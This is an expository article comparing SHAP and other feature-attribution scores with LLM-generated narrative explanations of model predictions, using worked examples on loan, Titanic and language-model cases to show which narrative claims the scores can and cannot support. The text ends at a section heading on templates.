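# Narrative Explanations and Feature Attribution: Which Reflects What a Model Computed

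## Scores, stories and the meaning of faithfulness

Explainable AI is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. One common kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input feature (a piece of information the model receives, such as a person's age) a number for its contribution to one prediction. Another kind is a text that connects the features into an account of why the model made the prediction. Most people outside the field find the numbers hard to use, yet *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act gives people affected by high-risk automated decisions a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation". Researchers have therefore begun to use large language models to turn the numbers into stories. A story can read well without matching what the model computed,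 and the numbers may not match it either.

Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, show both forms side by side for one loan applicant. She is 22, rents her home and wants to borrow 3,632 euros for a car. The model predicts that she is a good credit risk, with these scores:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
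| Credit amount | 3,632 euros | +0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.12 |
| Housing | rent | −0.04 |
| Purpose | car | −0.03 |
| Sex | female | −0.03 |

A plus sign means that the feature pushed the prediction toward bad risk, a minus sign that it pushed toward good. (The example's caption labels the case a high credit risk, apparently by mistake, since both of the texts that go with the scores give the prediction as good.)

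The first text is a description, which lists the attribution scores in words, one feature after another. Credit amount comes first as "the most important feature", with its value and its score of +0.13. Age is second with −0.12, and the list continues down to sex. The second text is a narrative, which connects the features in an ordered account of why the model made its prediction. The model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount", which pushes toward bad risk. Age "acts as the strongest counterweight", and renting "further softens the initial financial concern". The car and the applicant's sex add smaller effects in the same direction as age and renting, and together these features outweigh the credit amount. The narrative leaves out the scores, so a reader cannot tell that credit amount and age nearly cancel out.

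Cedro and Martens think descriptions and narratives differ in more than style. In their view, a description identifies what influenced the prediction, while a narrative explains why it happened. They expect a narrative to have a continuous structure, cause-effect mechanisms, and fluent, varied language. It is harder to say whether a table of five numbers holds enough information for anyone to explain why a prediction happened.

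### Where the scores come from

The numbers in the table are SHAP values, from a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the applicant's features one at a time, recording how far each moves the prediction. That distance depends on which features have already been added. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model used only the credit amount and age. The credit amount might move the prediction by +0.20 if it is added first, but by only +0.06 if it is added after age. SHAP averages over every possible order, here two, which gives +0.13. Age might move the prediction by −0.05 if added first and −0.19 if added second, an average of −0.12. The two moves add up to +0.01 in either order, and so do the two averages. Five features have 120 possible orders, and software for larger models uses shortcuts.

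LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each. It then fits a much simpler model to the results, counting the copies closest to the real applicant most heavily. The simpler model is usually a weighted sum of the features, and its weights are the scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) classes LIME as a local surrogate method because the simple model stands in for the complicated one, but only for cases close to the applicant's.

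Both methods feed inputs to the model and observe its outputs, but neither records the model's steps in between.

### Two kinds of story

The applicant's narrative is the kind that a person or program writes from the scores. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) automated this writing with GPT-4. They gave it a description of the dataset, an explanation of SHAP, the prediction, and a table of the feature values and scores, and asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made that prediction. GPT-4 did not see inside the model. The score table was its only evidence about the model, and the rest of the story had to come from the dataset description or GPT-4's general knowledge.

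In a self-explanation, a language model explains its own answer, sometimes by writing out reasoning before it answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates three forms with a model that predicts from a review whether a customer will buy a product. The review calls the product expensive but useful and of high quality. The model can write out steps (one negative point, two positive ones, so a purchase), name the words that mattered most, or describe a changed review that would have reversed the prediction. A self-explanation can thus be a list or a story, and it need not be based on a table of scores.

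Agarwal and colleagues warn against treating a language model's explanation of its own answer as first-hand testimony, even though the same model produced both. They argue that training on enormous amounts of human writing, and then on human ratings of answers, favours explanations that seem right to people but does not guarantee that an explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

### Faithful and plausible

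Faithfulness and plausibility are the usual names for two properties of explanations, and the terms come from research on explaining language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

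Suppose a lender's model, because of a fault in its training data, rejects every applicant whose postcode ends in an odd digit and accepts everyone else. One applicant has a low income, asks for a large loan and lives at a postcode ending in 7. An explanation that cites her income and the loan would convince almost anybody, but it would be wrong, because the model would reject her even if her income doubled. An accurate explanation would cite the last digit of her postcode, but most people would take it for a software bug. The form of the explanation makes no difference, since a score table with +0.30 for income and zero for the postcode would be just as plausible as a paragraph about income, and just as unfaithful.

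Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this situation. They conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

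How well people work with an explanation also does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because they would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others. The highlights would still misrepresent what the model used.

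Intuitiveness, or how easily a reader follows an explanation, is another separate property, since anyone can follow the sentence about the postcode without believing it. Many authors include intuitiveness in plausibility. Sun, for instance, describes a plausible explanation as one that appears coherent and understandable. Sun then adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal such as a more accurate decision.

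"True reasoning process" is hard to define, and researchers have mostly left it informal. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical substitute, counting an explanation as faithful if it helps people predict the model's answers to similar cases. The postcode explanation does very well by that standard, because an observer who has it can predict that moving next door, to a postcode ending in 8, would turn the rejection into an acceptance. The income explanation would lead the same observer to the wrong prediction.

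*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly, with two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input or the model's internal concepts. The model's training must also have included such altered states, because otherwise the test measures how the model responds to unfamiliar states.

These definitions make faithfulness measurable, but the one based on prediction limits it to the model's behaviour. Two models could give identical answers to every possible applicant through different calculations, and an explanation could then help an observer predict both equally well. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rely on an unstated assumption that two models which always agree must also reason in the same way. They do not defend this assumption, but they argue for treating faithfulness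 as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and will fail somewhere.

### Two links that can fail

When a narrative is written only from feature attribution scores, its faithfulness to the model requires both that the text match the scores and that the scores match what the model computed. A narrative can be completely faithful to the scores and still mislead if the scores are wrong.

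This is easy to miss because authors often use "faithful" for the first link alone. The automatic checker in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) compares a text with the scores and, if it finds no mismatch, returns the verdict "100% faithful to the SHAP table". Van den Bulck and colleagues treat the SHAP scores as the "ground truth" for grading a narrative. Both usages are reasonable for checking whether a text reports the scores correctly, but that check gives a reader no information about the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed definitions across the wider research on interpretable models and found similar inconsistency, with the same term used for different quantities and different terms used for the same one.

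Van den Bulck and colleagues give a clear example of narratives that contradict the scores they are based on. They trained a model on survey data from Saudi companies to predict which employees would leave. For employees with one to five years of work experience, the SHAP scores for that experience were always in the employee's favour. OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, writing narratives from those scores, presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. The researchers call such a statement a plausible falsehood because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores.

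*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested the second link by comparing SHAP scores with the effects of directly changing 116 internal features of a language model. These features are patterns that a separate tool had found in the model's internal activity. Features with larger scores tended to have larger effects, but the correlations were weak, at 0.26 and 0.28 in the two versions of the test. There was no reliable agreement on the direction of the effect. These figures should not be applied to credit scoring, because internal features of a language model differ greatly from the columns of a loan application. They do show that a correctly calculated SHAP value can mislead readers about what a change would do, and a narrative that reported such a value perfectly would repeat the error.

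Errors in the two links can also cancel out. If a score has the wrong sign and the writer reverses it based on common sense, the resulting sentence contradicts the table but describes the model correctly. A grader who had only the table would mark that sentence as an error.

Some statements come from neither the scores nor the model. In another of Van den Bulck and colleagues' datasets, on Portuguese school students, the model that predicted who would fail had no access to the students' health, and the prompt for the narratives stated this. When the prompt also included the health ratings, gpt-4o-mini still told some students in poor health that their health affected the outcome. We can tell that this is wrong about the model without trusting SHAP.

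### What a narrative adds to the scores

The applicant's narrative does well on the first link. The credit amount pushes toward bad risk, with a score of +0.13. Age is the strongest counterweight, with the largest negative score, −0.12. The four negative scores add up to −0.22, which outweighs the +0.13. A reader can quickly check these claims against the table.

The same reader cannot use the table to check "starts by looking at" or "building on that shift". These are process claims, statements about how the model worked, such as which feature came first or which features acted together. The table has no information about sequence, because SHAP averages over all possible orders. The narrative lists the features from the largest score to the smallest and presents that ranking as an order in time. A claim about which feature came first could be true of a single decision tree, which checks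 one feature after another, and reading the tree would show whether it is, but a model that adds up all the features at once has no first feature.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, classifies causal chains. In one type, two people each flip a coin and win if both coins come up heads, and it does not matter who flips first. In another, a switch sends current to a lamp and the current lights it, so the order is essential. Scores that simply add up are like the coins, but a narrative presents them as a sequence in which order matters, like the switch and the lamp.

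Narratives can also contain assumptions, which are statements about the world that the writer adds to say why a feature would matter. The applicant's narrative has hardly any, unless "financial concern" counts as one. It does not explain why being 22 should help somebody get a loan, and a writer who wanted to explain that would have to find a reason elsewhere. In the narratives about Saudi employees, gpt-4o-mini supplied such a reason, writing that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". Even if this is true of employees in general, it is not evidence about the model, because the model had learned only a statistical pattern linking experience to leaving, from data with no column for commitment.

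The three kinds of statement require different evidence. Claims about rank, sign or value can be checked against the table alone. Process claims require examining the model's internals, or at least experimenting on the model. An assumption can be checked against the world, but finding it true does not show that the model used it. A finished narrative mixes all three in equally confident sentences, sometimes within a single clause. The description of the applicant contains only the first kind, so anyone with the table can catch every misreported score in it, but not an error in the scores themselves.

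### The case for telling a story anyway

Miller's review is the best-known argument for going beyond a description of the scores, even though stopping there may seem safer if narratives add material that the scores cannot support. Drawing on more than 250 publications, he separates causal attribution, which is identifying the causes of an event, from explanation, which also involves choosing among those causes and conveying them to a particular person. Someone shown only the causes may be able to construct an explanation from them, but has not been given one. Miller thinks it is unreasonable to expect lay users to construct their own explanations for most AI models.

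The research he reviews suggests that people instead ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect one or two causes picked out of the many. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. People also find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A table of SHAP values fails to meet most of these expectations. It compares a prediction with the model's average prediction, but an applicant is more likely to want a comparison with the decision she expected, or the one her neighbour got. It also doesn't pick out a few causes. Martens and colleagues complain that SHAP gives a score to every feature, which in practice can mean dozens or hundreds, and that data scientists then struggle to explain to a lay person what the scores mean.

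Another advantage of written narratives is that people can at least grade the assumptions and claims they make about the model's process. A reader given only a table of scores will probably make up a story to explain them. That story will also contain such claims and assumptions, but nobody can grade them while they are only in the reader's head.

The theory of narrative gives more qualified support. *A Theoretical Framework for Narrative Explanation in Science* (Norris, Guilbert and colleagues, 2005), which Cedro and Martens build on, is about science teaching. It distinguishes a bare list of dated events from a chronicle, whose events share a subject, and from a narrative, whose events are also connected so that each makes sense in light of the others. A narrative explanation accounts for an event by describing what led up to it, treating some earlier events as causes of later ones. Norris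 and colleagues consider the most important features of a narrative to be particular events, past time and agents who act.

The loan applicant's scores have none of these. Being 22 and renting a home are standing facts about her, and the table records no events. The narrative has to add the missing elements, and it does so by presenting the model as an agent that looks at one thing and then changes its assessment in response to the next. Norris and colleagues applied a strict standard to a school text on how particles combine in chemical reactions. The text had been offered as an "explanatory story", but they concluded that it was probably not a narrative because it named no particular event and nothing in it happened before or after anything else. They saw more room for narrative in explaining unique events such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. A single prediction about a single person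 is also a unique event, so a true story about it may well exist, but the scores do not contain it.

Norris and colleagues found "moderate" evidence that narrative improves memory, interest and comprehension. Of the nearly 200 articles they collected, 26 were experiments that included both narrative and expository texts. Thirteen of these clearly favoured narrative, seven favoured it less clearly, and three favoured exposition. None of this research was about AI, and Norris and colleagues noted that the kind of text often mattered less than factors such as the reader's prior knowledge.

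They also cite research in which a good narrative made the information in it more plausible and persuasive. That helps a science teacher whose material is correct, but it also makes an explanation of a model more plausible whether or not the explanation is faithful. Miller writes that when an explainer aims to win a person's trust, persuading them that a decision was correct could in some cases matter more than conveying its true cause, and the explainer's goal then differs from that of the person who asked. For example, a bank may want a rejected applicant to accept the decision, while the applicant wants to know whether to contest it.

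## What the mathematics lets each form say

An applicant who wants to contest a loan decision needs to know which sentences in an explanation follow from the scores and which the writer added. For SHAP, this depends on a formula from game theory. A few models small enough to work out by hand show most of what the formula can support.

### How the formula divides a prediction

The formula originally divided a team's earnings among its players. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, describe how researchers apply it to models, with the features as players and the prediction as the earnings. Let v(S) stand for the model's average output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the other features take values drawn from the data. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is:

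SHAP value of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)]

The bracket holds the change in the average output when i joins, and n! is the number of possible orders. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.
- **Linearity:** if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
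- **Nullity:** a feature that never changes the output, whichever other features have joined, scores zero.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference get the same score.

The loan applicant's five scores add up to −0.09, which by efficiency means that these features together made her look slightly safer than the average applicant. The total is not enough to support the end of her narrative, where the favourable factors outweigh the credit amount and the model "therefore" classifies her as a good risk. That conclusion also requires the average prediction and the cutoff, which the table does not contain. If the average predicted risk were 0.65 and the cutoff 0.5, a total of −0.09 would leave her at 0.56, still a bad risk.

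### Different models with the same scores

Suppose two models each take two features, A and B, that both equal 1, and that a feature counts as 0 until it is added. One model multiplies the features and the other averages them, so both output 1.

| | A × B | (A + B)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Output with A alone | 0 | 1/2 |
| Output with B alone | 0 | 1/2 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
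| Credit if A joins first | A 0, B 1 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| Credit if B joins first | A 1, B 0 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |
| SHAP values | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 |

In the product model, the feature added last gets all the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. SHAP averages the credit over the two orders, so each feature gets 1/2, the same as in the averaging model. Yet removing A lowers the output to 0 in the product model and only to 1/2 in the averaging model. A model that outputs the larger of A and B also gives each feature a SHAP value of 1/2, but removing A leaves its output unchanged.

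A narrator who sees two scores of 1/2 could therefore write that both features were needed, that each contributed separately, or that either would have been enough. Each statement is true of only one of the three models, and the narrator cannot tell from the scores which model produced them.

Apart from the averaging, SHAP values cannot show the order of a model's steps because they depend only on its outputs. One program could compute A × B by checking A first and stopping if it is 0, and another could check B first. Their outputs match for every input, so their SHAP values match too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) makes this a requirement called implementation invariance, under which two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get identical scores, however they are built. The requirement is meant to keep scores from depending on unimportant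 details of a network. That is sensible for dividing credit, but no method that meets the requirement can show which step came first, even if the scores are calculated more precisely.

In the applicant's narrative, the model starts with the credit amount. But the model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and different trees can start with different features. Cedro and Martens tried forests of between 2 and 250 trees. Someone could test the claim that "most of the trees began with the credit amount" by counting the trees in the chosen forest that check that feature first, but the score of +0.13 would not support the claim.

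The narrative also describes the credit amount as pushing toward bad risk "on its own". That is true only of the orders in which the credit amount comes first, whereas the SHAP value averages over all orders. In another narrative for the same applicant, GPT-4.1 wrote that the factors "interacted to shape the model's final judgment". The scores don't show whether they did, because a model with no interactions could have produced the same scores.

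### Scores that carry an order or an interaction

Some methods keep information that SHAP averages away. A break-down plot, for example, shows the contributions for one order of the features instead of averaging over all orders. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) show how the order matters, using a random forest that predicts survival on the Titanic. The forest gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% chance of survival. If the analyst fixes his sex first, then his class and then his age, sex contributes −19 percentage points, class −7 and age +81. If age comes before class, sex still contributes −19, but age contributes +27 and class +48.

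Second class thus counts against the boy in one order and strongly for him in the other. Gosiewska and Biecek's explanation is that most second-class passengers were adults, while a child in second class had a high chance of surviving. A narrator could truthfully write, "Given only that he was male and in second class, the model's average prediction was low, and adding his age raised it sharply." But the analyst chose this order, which need not match any sequence inside the forest. Another analyst could choose the other order and write an equally accurate story in which second class raises the boy's predicted chance of survival, so the narrator has to say which order the story follows.

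Gosiewska and Biecek prove that a SHAP value is the average of a feature's break-down contributions over all orders. They suggest also showing how much those contributions vary. For the boy, showing the variation would support the sentence "second class counted for or against him, depending on whether his age was already known", which a single average cannot support.

Their program, iBreakDown, looks for pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. They ran it on 28 datasets, with four models per dataset and 50 predictions per model. According to their tables, it found at least one interaction in about half of the 1,400 random-forest predictions, including 14 of the 50 on German credit data. They give the share across all models as about 71% in the text, but the tables add up to 36%. The program also reported interactions in 205 of 1,400 predictions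 from models designed to have none. They attribute these false positives to correlations in the data, and none came from the credit data, so the 14 are fairly credible. If Cedro and Martens' forest behaves similarly, "the factors interacted" would be true for roughly a quarter of applicants, and a narrator who has only SHAP values cannot tell which ones.

Interaction scores give each pair of features a number of its own. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, start from this quantity:

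v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

It is zero if the two features do not interact. When the explanation covers single features and pairs, a single feature's score is the change it makes by joining first. A pair's score is the quantity above, computed with the features that precede both members of the pair already present and averaged over all orders. With only two features, the results are:

| Model | A | B | Pair | Sentence the scores support |
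|---|---|---|---|---|
| A × B | 0 | 0 | 1 | The features counted only in combination |
| (A + B)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Each feature counted separately |
| Larger of A and B | 1 | 1 | −1 | Either feature would have been enough |

These scores distinguish all three models, although they still contain no sequence. They also make the tables longer, since ten features have 45 pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that the pair scores absorb any interactions among three or more features.

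The choice of index also matters. The older Shapley interaction index gives the product model 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for the pair, which add up to 2 although the output is only 1. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls this loss of efficiency a critical caveat. A narrator who took the numbers literally would credit A and B with separate effects that the product model does not have.

Frye and colleagues put information about causes in the world into the scores. Their asymmetric Shapley values replace the equal weights on all orders with weights the analyst chooses. One option is to use only orders in which known causes come before their effects, such as age before education. The resulting scores satisfy every axiom except symmetry. Frye and colleagues applied this to a neural network that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They put age, sex, race and native country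 before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours. (These were scores averaged over the whole dataset, and show how much each feature contributed to the model's accuracy.)

For the loan applicant, a causal order would put age and sex before housing and the loan request. A narrative written from scores based on this order could begin with her age and truthfully state how far it moved the prediction before anything about her home or the loan was known. The published narrative begins with the credit amount, probably one of the last of these facts to be settled. The order comes from the analyst in either case, and *shapr* (2025), a software package that calculates asymmetric values, requires the user to supply the causal order. Frye and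 colleagues stress that their method describes causal structure in the data, not the steps by which the model reaches its prediction. An analyst can also reverse the weighting, putting effects before causes, to emphasise immediate causes over root ones.

### What a score implies about changing a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a feature's attribution to infer how changing that feature would affect the prediction can be no better than guessing. Many readers will make this kind of inference when they learn that the credit amount pushed the prediction toward bad risk and conclude that a smaller loan would have helped.

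To see why, suppose a model uses only income, and predicts 0.7 for this applicant and 0.5 on average. By efficiency, her income scores +0.2. It gets that score whether a small raise would increase her prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged. The score compares her with other applicants, some with very different incomes, but she is asking about a small change to her own income.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers methods that are complete (also called efficient) and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a reference input to the actual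 one.

To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues take any two behaviours near the applicant's value, such as a prediction that rises with income and one that falls. They keep each behaviour fixed near that value and change the model elsewhere until the feature gets whatever score they want. This produces two models, one with each behaviour, in which the feature has the same score. For any rule that tries to tell the behaviours apart from the score alone, the guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves.

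The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, that some of the baseline data lie outside the range in question, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to include the bent ones. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and their scores usually do reveal the behaviour. The theorem does not cover features with only two values. Strictly, it does not cover random forests either, because their output changes in steps, but the one-feature example works equally well with a stepped curve.

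The theorem shows only that any given rule will fail on some model in the family. The rules might work better on models trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied single features by up to 10% of their range and compared the results with what the scores implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behavior near the case in question, did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing.

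A score of zero can mislead too. Consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of A and B is present. With both present it outputs 0, and both features have a SHAP value of 0, because adding either one first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers the output by 1. Yet removing either feature changes the output to 1. The nullity axiom guarantees that an unused feature scores zero, but the converse doesn't hold. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who, in a study of clinical trials, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

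As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model again with changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch more than 90% of the cases in which a model reacts to a set of ten features, with no false alarms, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. An applicant with one specific alternative in mind needs only one run. A narrator who had done that run could report the result without using a score, for example "with a loan of 3,000 euros, the prediction would have been the same".

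### Baselines and conflicting scores

Every SHAP value depends on a baseline, which the analyst can change. In the product model, A and B score 1/2 each against a baseline in which both are absent. Against a person who lacks A but has B, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Both sets of scores are correct for their baselines. "B made no difference" is true in comparison with people who also have B, so a narrator needs to state the comparison, but the applicant's narrative omits it.

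The analyst must also decide how to fill in features that have not joined yet. The usual version of SHAP takes their values from other people in the data, even if the resulting combination makes no sense. Frye and colleagues give the example of someone who has never married but whose family relationship is "husband". An alternative version draws only values that fit the features already present. In the income model, the usual version gave marital status a higher score than family relationship, while the alternative gave them equal scores because the two are so closely correlated. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers showing that the alternative can give large scores to completely irrelevant features. It could give an applicant's sex a score even if the model never uses it, because sex helps predict other features that the model does use. The sentence "The model took her sex into account"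 would then be false even though it matched the table.

Different methods can also conflict on the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Gosiewska and Biecek published these scores for the boy on the Titanic:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break-down (sex, class, age) | Break-down (sex, age, class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.27 |
| Sex | +0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
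| Class | −0.03 | +0.24 | −0.07 | +0.48 |

The LIME and SHAP scores have opposite signs for all three features. A narrative written from the LIME scores would say that the boy survived because of his sex and despite his age, and one written from the SHAP scores would say the reverse. Each narrative could match its own scores perfectly. Gosiewska and Biecek write that it is unclear which explanation is the most reliable. They suspect that interactions between features cause the conflict, since the methods would give similar results for a model that only adds up its features.

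Methods that share most of their axioms can disagree too. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with the value 1, because only that feature limits the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output stays at 0 until both features take their actual values. They say that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". A narrator could describe the smaller number as decisive or the two as jointly necessary, and both descriptions are true of this model. An equal split of credit would not by itself support either description.

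### What counts as a feature in a language model

A loan application has a fixed list of features, but a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that an attribution score therefore means little until the analyst specifies five things: the number to explain, what to hold fixed, which output to explain, how the model generates text, and which features may receive a score.

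In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, "Le chien est" gets much of the credit for "noir", because it helps predict what kind of word comes next. If the analyst holds the French words fixed and scores only the prompt, the credit goes mainly to "black".

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The words the model had already written received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) 10%, and formatting markers 36%. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed, nearly half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed on average. Switching between a token's probability and its logarithm also reordered the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of only 0.47 between the two orderings. These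 figures come from one attribution method and one fairly small model, and longer answers might give different shares.

Nguyen warns against reading high scores for a model's own words as evidence that the prompt did not matter. Suppose a model puts an invented fact into a summary, and the scores for that fact fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary. Those words may themselves depend on the source document, and the scores do not trace that dependence, so a narrator who writes that the document played no part in the error could be wrong. The same problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning is an input to the answer, and it can score highly without being an accurate account of how the model used the question.

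Nguyen also found a case outside Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which covers only complete methods. Nguyen tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Integrated Gradients scores for this model did not add up as completeness requires. The median gap was 47% of the change in output, and it fell to 17% when Nguyen fixed the choice of sub-networks. Because the theorem doesn't apply, it can't be used to prove that these scores can be uninformative, but that is not evidence that they are right. Deletion tests provide better evidence, since the rankings beat random ones for 91% of the tokens that Nguyen explained.

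### Formal conditions for faithfulness

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, call a method order-faithful if any change it ranks above another has the larger average effect on the model's output. "Order" here means order of size, not the sequence of steps. An order-faithful method can still get the sizes wrong, so Gat and colleagues consider the condition necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

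An explanation method provably ranks the effects of concepts in the right order if it compares the model's outputs on pairs of texts that differ in one concept. For example, one pair changes "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter" in a restaurant review and leaves the food and decor alone. A method that uses only the observed data can fail, because a hidden factor could reverse the true ranking without changing the explanation. The guarantee assumes that the altered texts are right on average and that the analyst is right about what causes what. In experiments, texts from a language model with a few examples to follow gave an average error of 0.30 in the estimated effects, compared with 0.66 for reviews picked at random.

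SHAP can fail the same test on a single prediction. Take the model A × B + 0.6 × C, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. By linearity, the SHAP values are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C. But removing C lowers the output by 0.6, while removing A lowers it by 1. A narrative with C as the most important feature would match the SHAP ranking but put the effects of removal in the wrong order.

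*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets two stricter conditions, agreement (the scores predict the effects of changes) and validity (the model's training included the altered states). Under the agreement condition, identical scores can be faithful to one model and unfaithful to another. If we read a SHAP value of 1/2 as a prediction that removing A will lower the output by 1/2, the prediction is right for the averaging model, too small by 1/2 for the product model, and too large by 1/2 for the model that outputs the larger feature.

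According to the paper, SHAP often fails on validity because the usual ways of marking a piece of text as absent produce inputs the model has never seen. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which trained its own language model with words masked out so that a missing word would be a familiar input. Guide Labs faults written reasoning on agreement, because nothing in ordinary training ties the text to the computation that produces the answer. The company has an interest in these conditions because it designed its own model to meet them, but they make sense for other models too.

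A narrative can be tested for agreement only if its sentences predict something. For example, "A smaller loan would have changed the decision" predicts the result of another run of the model, but "The model starts by looking at the credit amount" doesn't predict how the output would change for a different application.

The paper adds further conditions for a model to count as inherently interpretable, and two of them apply naturally to the wording of narratives. First, the variables in an explanation must be part of the computation. The forest uses the credit amount, but the applicant's narrative also says that renting softens an "initial financial concern", which is not one of the forest's inputs. Second, the human description of a variable must be accurate. The paper gives the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The variable's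 score could correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, but a reader who trusted the label would still not know that gender was involved.

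## How scores are turned into narratives and how the text is graded

When a language model writes a narrative, its prompt determines which sentences can be supported. Most systems build the prompt in similar steps. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these steps with a model that predicts house prices.

Their program calculates the SHAP values for one house, sorts them by absolute value, and keeps the largest few. It writes each selected feature as a name, a value and a score, for example a living area of 2,090 square feet with a score of 16,382.07. It then adds a line on how to read this format and another stating that the model predicts house prices, so that the language model can report the scores in dollars. In the narrative from their example, the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and a second floor of 983 square feet adds about $16,200.

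Dropping the smaller scores keeps the text short, but the remaining scores no longer add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. In an example from *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a model forecasts that a household will use 175.44 kilowatt-hours of electricity in the next week, 23.44 above the average prediction. The prompt has scores for five of the nine features, and these add up to only +5.35. The text names last week's consumption as the main driver, at about 12 kilowatt-hours, and correctly reports the other scores it mentions. It doesn't mention that more than three quarters of the gap must come from features without a score in the prompt.

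Designers also add descriptions of the features, because few readers would know that "lag_1" means last week's consumption. Some add averages, which a writer needs in order to use words like "larger". Zytek and colleagues left the averages out of their prompts, which caused trouble with a model that detects malware in PDF files. Their sample narratives for one set of files used phrases such as "the large metadata size", and GPT-4o, the language model that wrote their narratives, copied the style without any information about how large such files usually are.

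### Templates, instructions and examples

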